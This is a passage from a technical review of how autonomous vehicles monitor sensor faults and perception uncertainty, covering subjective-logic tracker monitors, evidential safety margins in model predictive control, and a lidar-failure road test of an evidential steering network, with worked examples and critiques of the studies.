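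Schumann and colleagues let the path planner cross conflicting cells at an extra penalty of 5 per meter, so it takes a detour if a short one exists. The software that sets the speed must keep the car from driving over these cells but may let it approach them carefully. Conflicting cells less than 5 meters away count as occupied, and the path planner has to look for another path.

Approaching a conflicting area makes sense because a rotated lidar misplaces nearby objects less than distant ones. A five-degree rotation shifts an object by 1.3 meters at a distance of 15 meters but only 0.4 meters at 5 meters. In one simulated scene, the misaligned lidars made a narrow passage look blocked, and a conventional planner searched for a way around it. With the new rules, the car entered the passage, the conflicting area shrank as the car got closer, and the car reached its goal.

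In another scene, the car had to park beside other cars. The conflict did not shrink, as happens when a lidar is shifted instead of rotated. The disputed cells became occupied at 5 meters, and the planner moved the parking position. A conventional planner would have chosen the new position from the start.

These individual demonstrations do not include collision rates over many runs. Passing the conflicts to the software that sets the speed was still future work. The distances suit parking lots better than highways, because a car braking at 5 m/s² can stop within 5 meters only if it is traveling at about 25 km/h or less.

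Schumann and colleagues would also let the car continue as planned if the score is high but the planned path crosses no conflicting cells. This rule seems risky because a conflict can arise only where both lidars see the same cells. Where only the misaligned lidar has a view, it can misplace an obstacle without causing a conflict, and the path would look clear.

### Checking a tracker against its own predictions

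Trackers estimate the position and speed of other road users from a series of measurements. The usual algorithm, the Kalman filter, predicts each measurement and how far off that prediction is likely to be. If the filter's assumptions about motion and noise are correct, the differences between the measurements and the predictions, called residuals, follow a normal distribution with the predicted spread.

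The standard consistency test uses the normalized innovation squared (NIS), which for one coordinate is the squared residual divided by its predicted variance. The NIS should therefore average 1, and its average over 35 measurements should fall between 0.59 and 1.52 in 95% of cases. If the standard deviation of the residuals rises by half, the average moves toward 2.25 and the filter fails the test.

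Griebel, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective Logic*, turn the same residuals into an opinion. Their software divides each residual by its predicted standard deviation and sorts the result into one of several bins. Each measurement counts as evidence for the bin its result falls in, and cumulative fusion adds up the evidence from the last 35 measurements. The assessment score is the degree of conflict between the resulting opinion and one that represents a perfect normal distribution.

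The degree of conflict includes the factor 1 − u, where u is the ignorance mass, so the score stays low while evidence is scarce. For example, with five bins, a prior weight of 5, and each measurement counted as one observation, u is 0.5 after five measurements and 0.125 after 35. The score therefore cannot exceed 0.5 during the first five measurements, however bad they are.

The team tested the monitor in simulation with two sensors that measured an object's position along a line.

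| Simulated change | Average NIS | Subjective-logic score |
|---|---|---|
| Noise jumps at steps 105 and 210 | Leaves its 95% range after a small delay, then dips at times | Rises after a small delay, with sharper edges and fewer dips |
| One sensor's noise drifts from 1 to 3 meters | Stays in range until about step 40 | Separates the two sensors after about 40 steps |
| Object brakes from 35 to 5 m/s, then accelerates again | Leaves its range for both sensors | Rises for both sensors, more smoothly |

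Both methods detected the same changes at about the same time. The study gives no figures for the delay after a jump and no false-alarm rates, so the main reasons to prefer subjective logic are its steadier signal and the extra ignorance value. At ten measurements a second, 40 steps take four seconds, during which a vehicle at 30 m/s travels 120 meters, although a slow drift does little harm at first.

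The ignorance mass measures how much evidence the verdict is based on, so it does not track the fault here. It fell steadily during the drift while the sensor was getting worse, and it peaked after the sudden jumps only because the software discarded its older evidence. A controller should use the score as the alarm and the ignorance mass to judge how far to trust that alarm.

*Online Performance Assessment of Multi-Sensor Kalman Filters Based on Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Heinzler and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to nonlinear filters and to the overall performance of several sensors, again in simulation. *Self-Assessment for Multi-Object Tracking Based on Subjective Logic* (Griebel, Dehler and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to many objects at once and added recordings from KITTI, a public driving dataset. *Towards an Advanced Self-Monitoring Tracking Module* (Griebel, Scheible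 and colleagues, 2024) combined the standard statistical tests with subjective logic, using the test results as the evidence for the opinion.

A tracker could also use the result to correct itself. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering Based on Subjective Logic Self-Assessment* (2024) describes several ways to adjust the filter's noise assumptions while it runs. A Kalman filter weights sensors by the inverse of their variance, so two equally good sensors each have half the influence on the track. If the standard deviation of one sensor's noise triples and the filter adopts the new value, that sensor's influence falls to a tenth. This would be an effective form of discounting. However, the residuals would then match the new assumptions and the alarm would stop, so the software would need to record the change separately.

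### Detection delay and false alarms

A monitor that requires more evidence before raising an alarm gives fewer false alarms but reacts later. Suppose a measurement counts as a violation if it falls outside the range that should contain 95% of measurements. With a healthy sensor, 5% of measurements are violations. If a fault triples the spread of the residuals, about half are. The table compares three alarm rules at ten measurements a second, all with a threshold of 30% violations.

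| Alarm rule | Healthy measurements that set off the alarm, per hour | Average delay | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of the last 10 | 414 | 0.6 s | 18 m |
| 6 of the last 20 | 12 | 1.2 s | 36 m |
| 9 of the last 30 | 0.4 | 1.8 s | 54 m |

Tripling the window cuts false alarms by a factor of about 1,000 but also triples the delay. Milder faults are harder to detect. If only 20% of measurements are violations, the last rule is in alarm just 13% of the time, and lowering the threshold would increase false alarms.

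The calculation assumes that a healthy sensor's violations are independent. In traffic, they often occur in succession, for instance when the car ahead brakes, so real false-alarm rates would probably be higher.

Griebel and colleagues try to reduce this trade-off by keeping two opinions, one from the last 35 measurements and one with a longer memory. While the two agree, the monitor combines them to get a steadier result. If their degree of conflict exceeds 0.25, it discards the older evidence so that a long healthy record does not hide a new fault. The monitor still needs enough recent measurements to detect the change.

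### Identifying the faulty sensor

Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that their software cannot determine which of the two lidars is right without further information, so their method blocks or avoids places but never discounts a lidar.

A Kalman filter also has a motion model, which describes how a real object can move. In the drift test, only the worsening sensor's measurements disagreed with the model's predictions, so the monitor could identify that sensor. When the object braked, both sensors' measurements disagreed with the predictions at once. Simultaneous disagreement suggests that the motion model is wrong and the sensors are fine, so a controller would be wrong to distrust every sensor with a high score.

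The motion model does not help detect a constant offset. If a single sensor reports every position one meter too far to the left, the predictions also shift one meter to the left, and the residuals look normal. If one of two equally noisy sensors has this offset, the track settles halfway between them. Their residuals are then half a meter in opposite directions, and nothing in the filter shows which sensor is wrong. A frozen position reading would conflict with the predictions for a moving car but not for a parked one.

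With a third source, a majority vote can identify the faulty one. In *Online Performance Assessment of Multi-Source-Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems Using Subjective Logic*, Orf, Ochs and colleagues (2025) monitor three estimates of the car's position, which come from odometry (adding up the car's movements), satellite navigation, and a method that builds a map while locating the car in it. Their approach is based on the Kalman monitor by Griebel and colleagues but compares the three systems with each other instead of with fixed assumptions. The team drove a converted Audi A6 through a tunnel, where satellite signals are poor, and reported that the approach was feasible. Like any majority vote, it would fail if two of the systems drifted in the same way.

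### Information from roadside sensors

A car can also receive data from external sensors. At an intersection with buildings close to the road, for example, laser scanners on poles can send it a list of objects that its own sensors cannot detect. *Subjective logic reasoning* notes that a car often has to judge such a source quickly, from a few measurements that may contradict each other.

Müller and colleagues combine the map check described earlier with three others. The first compares the roadside unit's past predictions with where objects went. The second compares the unit's list of objects with what the approaching car's laser scanner detects. The third checks whether the unit reports that car in the right place, given the unit's stated uncertainty.

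The team recorded 14 approaches to a real intersection, and people labeled the roadside unit as faulty in seven of them, for example because it had missed an object. The estimated reliability was above 85% in every sound case and below 75% in every faulty one. Because the sample is small, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 35% at 95% confidence, even though there were no false alarms in the seven sound cases.

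The recordings contained no map errors, so Müller and colleagues created some by shifting all the reported objects east. The map check's reliability estimate fell as the shift grew and reached zero at 2.25 meters, where the shifted positions put objects' paths through houses.

The method reduces detection delay by giving serious errors extra weight. When the car detected a bicycle that was missing from the roadside unit's list, the unit's estimated reliability fell sharply and then recovered slowly as correct reports came in. However, one mistake by the car's own scanner could wrongly lower the estimated reliability of a working roadside unit.

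The prediction check has the same weakness as the Kalman monitor. It assumed constant speed, so a vehicle that slowed down reduced the estimated reliability to about 60% in one example. The comparison with the car's own scanner is stronger evidence, but it works only where the two fields of view overlap and when the car is close to the intersection. The car needs the unit most in the area its scanner can't see, and there it has to assume that the unit is as reliable as it is elsewhere.

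### Combining monitors across the vehicle

A car with separate monitors for its grid, trackers and position needs a way to combine their results. Wodtko, Griebel and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Self-Assessment Framework for Autonomous Driving Stacks Using Subjective Logic*, propose that every monitor report an opinion, so that later software can combine these opinions without changes to the driving functions.

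*Functionality Assessment Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems using Subjective Networks* (Orf, Ochs and colleagues, 2025) adds a graph of which components use each other's data. For example, a planner depends on the map and on the car's estimated position, so a wrong position makes its output unreliable even if the planner itself has no fault. Engineers can use the graph to trace the problem to its source. The team tried the framework on real data from their vehicle.

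Their framework uses cumulative fusion to combine several monitors of one component, so a contradiction between two monitors would not raise the ignorance mass, just as a contradiction between two sensors would not.

In newer work, researchers aim to connect these measurements to driving decisions. Fraunhofer IKS's *CONTROL* describes a 24-partner project that runs from October 2025 to September 2028. The institute is developing fusion software that measures inconsistencies between lidar, camera and radar in real time and adjusts the vehicle's control decisions accordingly.

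## Driving in simulation with evidential uncertainty in the controller

An uncertainty estimate that ranks recorded inputs well can still lead to bad driving. The car may collide with something if it responds too weakly to the uncertainty, or fail to reach its destination if it responds too strongly. Closed-loop tests can measure both failures. *DRO-EDL-MPC* (Ham and Ahn, 2025) reports such a test, in which a simulated car steers around an obstacle. An evidential network estimates the obstacle's position, and the controller leaves more room when that estimate is more uncertain.

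### From network output to safety margin

The car uses model predictive control (MPC). The software predicts where different sequences of steering and acceleration would take the car over the next 40 time steps. Among the sequences that satisfy the safety constraint, it chooses the one with the lowest total penalty for leaving the planned route and changing the controls abruptly. It carries out only the first step of that sequence, then plans again. The safety constraint is that a circle around the car must not overlap a circle around the obstacle.

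Since the obstacle's position is uncertain, the constraint needs a measure of risk. Ham and Ahn use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst outcomes, here the worst 10% (ε = 0.9). If position errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, one in ten exceeds 1.28σ in a given direction, and those errors average 1.755σ.

CVaR is reliable only if the assumed distribution is right. The controller therefore uses an ambiguity set, a collection of distributions that might each be the true one, and requires the constraint to hold for the worst of them. The set comes from the network's Normal-Inverse-Gamma output, which gives the plausibility of every combination of mean μ and variance σ². For each axis, the set contains the most plausible combinations, up to a total probability of about 95%, or about 90% for both axes together.

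Searching the whole set at each step would be slow, so the software uses only its extreme values, which it looks up in a precomputed table. It enlarges the obstacle on each axis by:

h = (μ_max − μ_min)/2 + δ · σ_max

where δ is the 1.755 from above. The first term covers doubt about the mean position and the second covers scatter around it. In this worked example, β is 0.08 square meters and all other values except α and ν are in meters:

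| α | ν | Data noise | Ignorance | First term | Second term | Margin h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| 1.5 | 16 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Noise and ignorance are standard deviations here. From the first row to the second, only ignorance rises, and the margin grows by a meter. In the last row, α falls instead, which doubles both noise and ignorance, and the margin grows almost as much.

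The software then adds h to the obstacle's radius on each axis and draws a circle around the resulting square. For an obstacle with a radius of 1.2 meters, the circle has a radius of 2.7 meters in the first row and 4.1 meters in the second. With no uncertainty, the radius would still be 1.7 meters, so the method also includes a fixed margin.

Ham and Ahn prove that a car that stays outside the enlarged obstacle satisfies the CVaR constraint for every distribution in the set. They take the network's output as given, so if the network underestimates the uncertainty, the set is too small and the proof does not guarantee safety.

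However, the degeneracy of evidential regression does little harm here, because the margin sums noise and ignorance. Across the four splits of a single predicted curve in the earlier table, h differs by at most about 13%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar obstacles

Ham and Ahn tested the controller in CARLA with a static obstacle. Their perception network, MEDL-U, estimates an object's position from laser points, a camera image and the rectangle that a separate image detector draws around the object. It had been trained only on cars in KITTI.

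In the "confident" case, the obstacle was a car and the lidar was at the same height as in the training data. In the "uncertain" case, the obstacle was a motorcycle and the lidar was at a different height. Each method had 100 runs, and only the safety constraint differed between methods:

- The single-estimate controller treats the predicted position as exact.
- The CVaR controller estimates a distribution from five predictions.
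- The Wasserstein controller adds an ambiguity set of fixed size around that distribution. (The Wasserstein distance measures how far one distribution is from another.)
- An older evidential method builds its ambiguity set from the variances of μ and σ².

In the table, distance is the average closest approach to the obstacle's estimated center, in meters, over successful runs.

| Method | Confident: arrived | Confident: collided | Confident: distance | Uncertain: arrived | Uncertain: collided | Uncertain: distance |
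|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single estimate | 100% | 0% | 2.6 | 0% | 100% | – |
| CVaR | 93% | 0% | 5.5 | 72% | 28% | 6.8 |
| Wasserstein | 29% | 0% | 7.7 | 65% | 2% | 11.4 |
| Older evidential | 78% | 0% | 2.6 | – | – | – |
| DRO-EDL-MPC | 100% | 0% | 5.0 | 95% | 2% | 8.0 |

The single-estimate controller hit the motorcycle every time. The Wasserstein and evidential controllers each collided in 2% of runs, but the evidential one reached its destination far more often. With 100 runs, the evidential controller's true collision rate could be as high as 7% at 95% confidence.

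In the confident case, where no method collided, the evidential controller passed the obstacle at nearly twice the distance of the single-estimate controller. This extra caution is harmless on a wide road but could prevent the car from getting past the obstacle on a narrow one.

Ham and Ahn describe their evidential method as the only one that is less cautious when perception is confident and more cautious when it is not. The distances support a weaker claim, that it adjusts more than the Wasserstein and CVaR methods do. From the confident to the uncertain case, the average distance rose by 59% with the evidential method, 49% with the Wasserstein method and 22% with CVaR.

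The evidential margin added no noticeable computing time. Each optimization took about 0.2 seconds, similar to the single-estimate controller, while the Wasserstein method took more than a second. Even 0.2 seconds would use up all the time the *Sensor-Centric Survey* allows between camera input and wheel response.

### Did model ignorance prevent the collisions?

The test changed the obstacle and the lidar height together. Ham and Ahn attribute the uncertainty to the motorcycle, because the network had trained only on cars, but the new lidar height could have caused some or all of it. Testing a motorcycle with the lidar at its usual height and a car with the lidar moved would separate the two effects.

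It is also unclear whether ignorance rose more than noise did, since the results include neither value. In the uncertain scenarios, α had probably fallen to 2 or less, because the older evidential method, which works only if α is above 2, could not run in any of them. A low α raises noise and ignorance by the same factor, as in the last row of the worked example. The network's total uncertainty evidently rose enough for the car to avoid most collisions. Total uncertainty is enough for passing an obstacle, but deciding whether to distrust the lidar requires knowing how much of it is ignorance.

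The comparison omits an obvious baseline, a simpler controller that uses a single estimate plus a fixed extra margin of a few meters. That controller might have done equally well. The road seems to have had plenty of room, since the evidential controller passed the motorcycle at an average of 8 meters and still arrived in 95% of runs. An adaptive margin should be most useful where the road is too narrow to pass every obstacle at a large distance, so a fair test would include a narrow gap.

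The loop is also only partly closed. The software reads the sensors once, before the car starts moving, and the controller keeps replanning from that single estimate of the obstacle for the whole run. On a real road, the estimate would change as more laser returns came in, and the margin might grow and shrink moment to moment. In this setup, a lidar that failed just after the first reading would have no effect.

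A motorcycle and a new mounting height are unfamiliar input, not a sensor failure. Larger margins help when the image detector places an object incorrectly. If the camera failed, the detector would presumably draw no rectangles, so there would be no obstacle to enlarge and the car would follow its route as if the road were clear.

### Separate responses for noise and ignorance

*EVORA* (Cai, Ancha and colleagues, 2023) presents an off-road controller that responds differently to data noise and ignorance. Its network predicts traction, the ratio of the robot's actual speed to its commanded speed. Bushes that look alike may let the robot through or nearly stop it, so the network predicts a distribution of traction values for each patch of ground to capture this noise. The method measures ignorance with a density estimate for the patch's features, as in the density-based classifiers described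 earlier.

To account for noise, the planner simulates each path with pessimistic traction, the average over the worst part of the predicted distribution. It may still choose a shortcut through bushes if the time saved is worth the risk. To account for ignorance, it adds a large penalty to any path that crosses a patch where the density is below a threshold, because the traction prediction there is unreliable.

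Cai and colleagues tested this in simulations built from recordings of two forests, one for training and one for testing. They chose two routes through the most difficult parts of the test forest and ran each 10 times per threshold. Avoiding unfamiliar terrain raised the success rate by up to 30%, but the robot took longer to arrive. The gain would probably be smaller on average routes.

At a threshold of 0, the planner avoids only terrain with a lower density than anything in the training data. Higher thresholds also rule out some terrain that appears in the training data. The success rate approached 100% at 0.75, where the planner accepted only terrain whose features were very common in training, so some of the improvement may come from general caution.

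Cai and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot outdoors. It had trained on five minutes of walking in an area with much shorter vegetation. Without the penalty, the robot got stuck and people had to steer it out. With the penalty at a threshold of 0, it needed no help and arrived sooner. Each version made only three round trips.

Neither test included a broken sensor, but in one simulated map, two areas of mulch got different confidence scores because one had many more cells that no sensor had observed. Missing data can therefore raise the reported ignorance, and a sensor that stops returning data might have the same effect. Corrupted images may be more dangerous because the traction network receives its terrain labels from a separate image network. Cai and colleagues warn that the system may fail if lighting or season makes a place look too different. If the image network mislabeled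 mud as short grass, the traction network would receive a familiar terrain label and output low ignorance.

A controller also needs a prediction for terrain it cannot avoid. In EVORA, the average prediction is a weighted mix:

p = (n₀p₀ + n·p_net) / (n₀ + n)

where p_net is the network's prediction, n its evidence, p₀ the prior and n₀ the prior's weight. With 20 traction values and a prior weight of 1 for each, 5 units of evidence leave 80% of the weight on the prior. EVORA's prior treats every traction value as equally likely, which is not much use for planning. Its successor, *PIETRA* (2024), uses a prior based on physics instead, so the robot falls back on a reasonable model when its training does not apply. A car could similarly fall back on a cautious estimate of its braking distance.

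### Correcting an overconfident network

EVORA's density estimate directly measures how unusual an input is. Evidential regression has no such component, and *ELLIPSE* (Dong, Chung and colleagues, 2026) found that the method's uncertainty was too low on inputs far from the training data. The paper's network converts a lidar scan into waypoints for a real robot that climbs stairs. Its predicted distributions matched its errors on the training data but were overconfident on the test data. Dong and colleagues attribute this to the network learning its uncertainty from its errors on familiar scans during training.

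The first correction added artificial scans to the training data, generated from positions slightly off the demonstrated path and paired with waypoints leading back to it. The second rescaled the uncertainty using held-out data. For instance, if regions meant to contain 90% of the true waypoints contained only 75%, the software would enlarge them. The rescaling assumes that errors in use will be about as large as those in the held-out data, and a sensor failure could easily violate that assumption.

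The planner follows uncertain waypoints less strictly. It also keeps earlier waypoints that the network was confident about, so one bad prediction does not throw the robot off course. A car could use the same approach to get through a few bad lidar scans, if the uncertainty rises on those scans. Dong and colleagues report a higher success rate than the baselines on real staircases, and prediction regions that contained the true waypoints more reliably.

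### Uncertainty that changes the plan

Reacting to every uncertain object would make a car needlessly slow. *Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that uncertainty about an object matters only if resolving it would change the car's path. The software generates several plausible versions of the scene, plans a path through each, and estimates how much better the plan would be if the true version were known. It queries a large model in the cloud only if the expected gain is big enough.

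In CARLA, this method halved the number of unnecessary requests compared with asking at fixed intervals, and raised the success rate by more than 6%. The method is not evidential, but the same test could be used to decide when high ignorance justifies slowing down. Enlarging obstacles already achieves part of this, because an uncertain object far from the route does not block the route.

Two other closed-loop studies from 2026 support using uncertainty in planning, though neither tests evidential methods. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) compared two driving systems on the nuPlan benchmark. The system that passed on its uncertainty about each object's class handled complex scenarios better.

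*Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* uses dropout uncertainty only in training, where half of the simulated drivers earn a reward for making their neighbors more uncertain. This raised the success rate on unfamiliar nuPlan scenes from 98.0% to 99.1%. The paper suggests that evidential methods could estimate the uncertainty with less computation, but it does not test them.

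### Driving with a damaged sensor

The best comparison for closed-loop driving with damaged sensors is VG-SAF, a non-evidential system from *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*. Its camera and lidar networks output a variance for each part of their input. During training, the software damages the inputs in 13 ways and scores the damage to each part from 0 to 1. The networks learn to raise the variance as the damage increases, in most cases to about 20 times the normal value for a part that is completely destroyed.

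The fusion stage gives less weight to parts with high variance. It also shifts weight from the less reliable sensor to the other, but keeps at least 15% on each. This differs from model ignorance because the networks have learned from examples what damage looks like.

The tests of VG-SAF used 36 CARLA routes that averaged 1.5 kilometers, with three runs per route. Each fault lasted the whole route. The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each collision or traffic violation.

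| System | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor only | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

VG-SAF scored 8.5 to 13.7 points higher than TransFuser, a standard fusion network that does not estimate reliability. The results don't include scores with healthy sensors, so they don't show how much the faults reduced performance. They also omit a car that switches off the damaged sensor and drives with the healthy one, which would show whether weighting each part of the input is worth the effort.

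Unlike the evidential driving studies, this one measured how the uncertainty responded to each fault. At high severity, the average variance rose to at least 3.2 times its normal value for 12 of the 13 faults, including 37.5 times for a complete loss of the camera signal and 58 times for a jammed lidar. The exception was a color shift, at 1.1 times. These are averages, so they do not give the rate of false alarms or missed faults.

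The system was worse at comparing the two sensors. The camera's share of the weight fell by only 0.11 when its signal was lost, while the lidar's fell by 0.47 when it was jammed. When both sensors were damaged, the weight on the camera features rose as the damage got worse, because the lidar's variance reacts more strongly to damage. Evidential networks trained with different values of λ would have a similar problem.

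The faults in the driving tests came from the same 13 types as in training, although some were more severe. They did not include a frozen or tilted lidar, and the jammed lidar delivered false returns instead of an empty point cloud. The paper acknowledges that the variance no longer shows which parts of the input are reliable when a signal is lost completely, and recommends adding a separate sensor-health signal or a fallback policy. VG-SAF also outputs an overall uncertainty for the planned path, which a safety controller could use to slow the car, but the driving tests included no such controller.

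## Road test of a steering network under lidar failure

Only one published study appears to have let an evidential network steer a full-size car while its sensor was failing. *Efficient and Robust LiDAR-Based End-to-End Navigation* (Liu, Amini and colleagues, 2021) describes this early test, in which a Toyota Prius followed a road using only lidar. Alexander Amini, a member of the team, was the lead developer of evidential regression. The estimated epistemic uncertainty only sets how much weight each steering prediction gets, and does not slow the car or alert a driver.

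### Several predictions for each place

For each lidar scan, the network predicts the curvature of the path the car should follow, at its current position and at one-meter intervals ahead. Curvature is one divided by the radius of the turn, so 0.010 per meter describes a bend with a radius of 100 meters. The software stores the predictions and uses odometry to match them to positions on the road. When the car reaches a point, the software has a current prediction for that point and several earlier ones.

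If the latest scan is bad, the earlier predictions may still be good. Liu and colleagues' method, Hybrid Evidential Fusion, takes a weighted average of all of them:

curvature = Σ λ_i x_i / Σ λ_i, with λ_i = 1 / Var_i

Here x_i is a predicted curvature and Var_i is its ignorance from evidential regression.

Suppose the car has two earlier curvature predictions, 0.010 and 0.012, with variances of 1 and 2. A failed scan then adds a prediction of 0.100, which is a turn with a radius of only 10 meters. Only the ratios of the variances affect the result, so their units don't matter. The last column of the table shows how far the car would be from its proper path after driving 10 meters at the fused curvature.

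| Fusion method | Variance of failed prediction | Fused curvature | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | 100 | 0.011 | 0.03 m |
| Evidential | 10 | 0.016 | 0.3 m |
| Evidential | 1 | 0.046 | 1.8 m |
| Plain average | – | 0.041 | 1.5 m |

A failed prediction with a variance of 100 has almost no effect on the fused result, but with a variance of 1 it makes evidential fusion do worse than a plain average. The method therefore helps only if the estimated ignorance rises when the sensor fails.

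However, the method doesn't need to separate ignorance from data noise. If a failure doubled both, the failed prediction would still lose half its weight. Good steering under failure would therefore show that the reported variance rose, but not that the network had distinguished ignorance from noise.

The method is called hybrid because the network has two output branches. One predicts the curvature x and learns from the ordinary absolute error. The other outputs the four evidential parameters, including its own curvature estimate γ. The car steers by x, but the variance measures uncertainty in γ. On familiar roads, x and γ should be close because both branches learn from the same recordings. On a failed scan, x could be badly wrong while the evidential branch outputs a low variance.

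The algorithm printed in the paper also seems to contain a mistake. It scales the weights so that they sum to 1, then divides the weighted sum by the number of predictions. In the example, that would turn 0.011 into 0.004, and the car would steer through a bend with a radius of about 90 meters as if the radius were 270 meters. Liu and colleagues report that the car followed the road well, so the extra division is probably a misprint.

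### The test on the Prius

The car's 64-beam lidar made ten scans a second. Liu and colleagues recorded 32 kilometers of suburban driving and used 29 for training and three for testing. They rotated some training scans by up to 10 degrees and adjusted the target steering to match, which taught the network to return to its lane. They describe no training on failed scans and treat the failures as unfamiliar input, which makes the test harder than one where the network has already seen the fault.

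In the main test, the car had to stay in its lane while the team triggered a lidar failure every 50 meters. They compared four versions:

- an ordinary network that used only its current prediction
- the hybrid network, also using only its current prediction
- the hybrid network with a plain average of current and earlier predictions
- the hybrid network with evidential fusion

The team repeated the trials twice at fixed speeds, with and without failures, and marked each human intervention on a map. Evidential fusion did best under failure. Plain averaging improved the driving when the lidar worked, but made the effect of a failure last longer, because the average included each failed scan's bad predictions for the next several meters.

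The best evidence in the study is the comparison between evidential fusion and plain averaging. Both methods can use the same curvature predictions and differ only in how they weight them. If evidential fusion steered better through the failures, the variance must usually have been higher for the failed scans than for the good ones. This is only indirect evidence that the variance tracks lidar failure, but it comes from a real car whose steering affected its next lidar scans.

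The size and reliability of the improvement are hard to judge. The paper calls it drastic but gives no totals for the interventions, and there were only two repetitions. The number of interventions also depends on when the safety driver decides to take over. MIT CSAIL's *More efficient lidar sensing for self-driving cars*, the laboratory's own account, reports fewer takeovers and says the system could withstand "severe sensor failures", but it gives no figures either. It lists bad weather and interaction with other vehicles as next steps.

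The study does give figures for a test without sensor failures. The team started the car at an angle to the road and counted the trial as a success if the car returned to a stable position within ten seconds.

| Version | Turned clockwise | Turned counterclockwise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, current prediction only | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Hybrid, current prediction only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
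| Plain average | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Evidential fusion | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

With a working lidar, evidential fusion and plain averaging tied. Their advantage over using only the current prediction is small compared with the reported spread of 0.07 to 0.08 in each average. Most of the benefit seems to come from using several predictions, and the evidential weights add little. In another test, the car also received a navigation map and drove through intersections. Liu and colleagues found that evidential fusion kept it close to a human driver's path, but they report no sensor failures in that test.

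### What the test did not measure

Liu and colleagues state that the network's uncertainty was reliably high during the failures, but they publish no uncertainty values, AUROC or false-alarm rate. They could have computed these from the recorded scans without more driving.

They also don't describe what a failed scan contained or how long each failure lasted. If the failures were empty point clouds, a simple count of laser returns would have caught them. The software could then have discarded the failed scan and steered by the earlier predictions. In the worked example, that gives 0.011, the same as evidential fusion. An evidential network is more useful if the scans were corrupted in ways a simple check would miss.

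Another simple baseline is the median of the stored predictions. It needs no uncertainty estimate, and in the example it is 0.012, close to the right answer. The median fails once more than half of the stored predictions are bad, whereas evidential fusion can still work with a single good one. Comparing the two would show how much the evidential weights contribute beyond protecting against occasional outliers.

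The study also omits an ensemble, probably because of the computation it requires. The network processed 11 scans a second on the Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots, which is just enough for a lidar that delivers ten. An ensemble of five such networks would process about two. But the Prius carried a more powerful computer, and an ensemble could have processed the recordings afterwards, so a comparison of the uncertainty estimates was still possible.

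### When the failure lasts

The method can bridge a failure only while good earlier predictions remain. The paper doesn't give the number of predictions per scan, so suppose there are ten, one for each meter from the car's current position to nine meters ahead. The car travels at 10 meters per second and so receives one scan per meter. Good predictions are 0.011 with a variance of 1, and failed ones are 0.100 with a variance of 100. If the lidar fails and stays off, the stored predictions run out as follows:

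| Failed scans in a row | Good predictions left | Evidential fusion | Plain average | Total confidence Σλ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.011 | 0.011 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.012 | 0.056 | 5.1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.018 | 0.091 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.1 |

Evidential fusion works well for nine scans, but then the fused curvature jumps from 0.018 to 0.100 within a meter. At 10 meters per second, a curvature of 0.100 would require sideways acceleration of 10 m/s², more than ordinary tires can provide even on a dry road. In practice, performance would probably start to decline earlier, because predictions made from farther away tend to be less certain and so have less weight.

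The jump occurs because the weights always sum to 1. When every prediction is bad, the software still averages them as it would good ones. Multiplying every variance by 100 would not change the steering. The method therefore produces no signal to slow down, stop or hand over control, although the car would need one most in a long failure.

The fix looks easy because the software already computes the sum of the weights before scaling them (last column of the table). This total confidence halves after five failed scans, while the steering is still good, so a controller could begin to brake before the stored predictions run out. As with other evidential outputs, engineers would have to set the braking threshold using recordings from a working lidar. Unfamiliar roads would also lower the total, which is acceptable if the only response is to slow down.

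Neither the weights nor this alarm would work if the lidar froze. The total confidence would stay near 10 while the car kept steering as if it were still on the stretch of road where the scan froze.

### Later vehicle trials

No road test published between 2022 and 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment. Among the driving examples in the 2024 survey by Gao and colleagues, only Liu and colleagues' system concerns vehicle control; the others concern perception and prediction. The Audi test by Orf and colleagues used subjective logic on a real car to monitor its position estimates, not to weight its steering.

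The closest later trial is the racing car in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles*, whose random-set network classifies the next turn. Unlike the Prius, this car responds to the level of uncertainty itself. Its software scales the requested speed according to the entropy of the prediction:

| Entropy (maximum 2.81) | Speed |
|---|---|
| Below 2.2 | 100% of the requested speed |
| 2.2 to 2.3 | 90% |
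| 2.3 to 2.4 | 80% |
| 2.4 to 2.6 | 60% |
| 2.6 or more | Throttle cut, full stop |

On a regular course, the car stayed close to the requested speed for about 35 seconds. It then slowed briefly in more complex turns and nearly stopped at times in the tight or ambiguous sections that followed. On a course with randomly placed and fallen cones, the entropy often exceeded 2.6 from about 15 to 45 seconds into the run, and the commanded speed repeatedly dropped to near zero. The trial shows a belief-function network can run on a real vehicle and slow it down on an unfamiliar layout.

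The near-stops on the regular course are a drawback because stopping in an ordinary bend on a public road could cause a collision. The thresholds also fail to catch an even split between a hard left and a hard right, which is dangerous but has an entropy of only 1, so the car would continue at the full requested speed. Entropy reaches 2.2 only when the network's belief is spread about as widely as an even split among four or five of the seven classes.

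The trial did not include sensor failures, and the results don't compare the number of crashes or cones hit with and without the speed control. The classifier uses only the camera, so its entropy would not directly reveal a lidar fault.

### Evidence of production use

There seems to be no public evidence that a production vehicle uses an evidential network to respond to sensor failure. Companies rarely publish their perception software, so we can infer little from this about what they run. Older belief-function methods do appear in open-source driving software.

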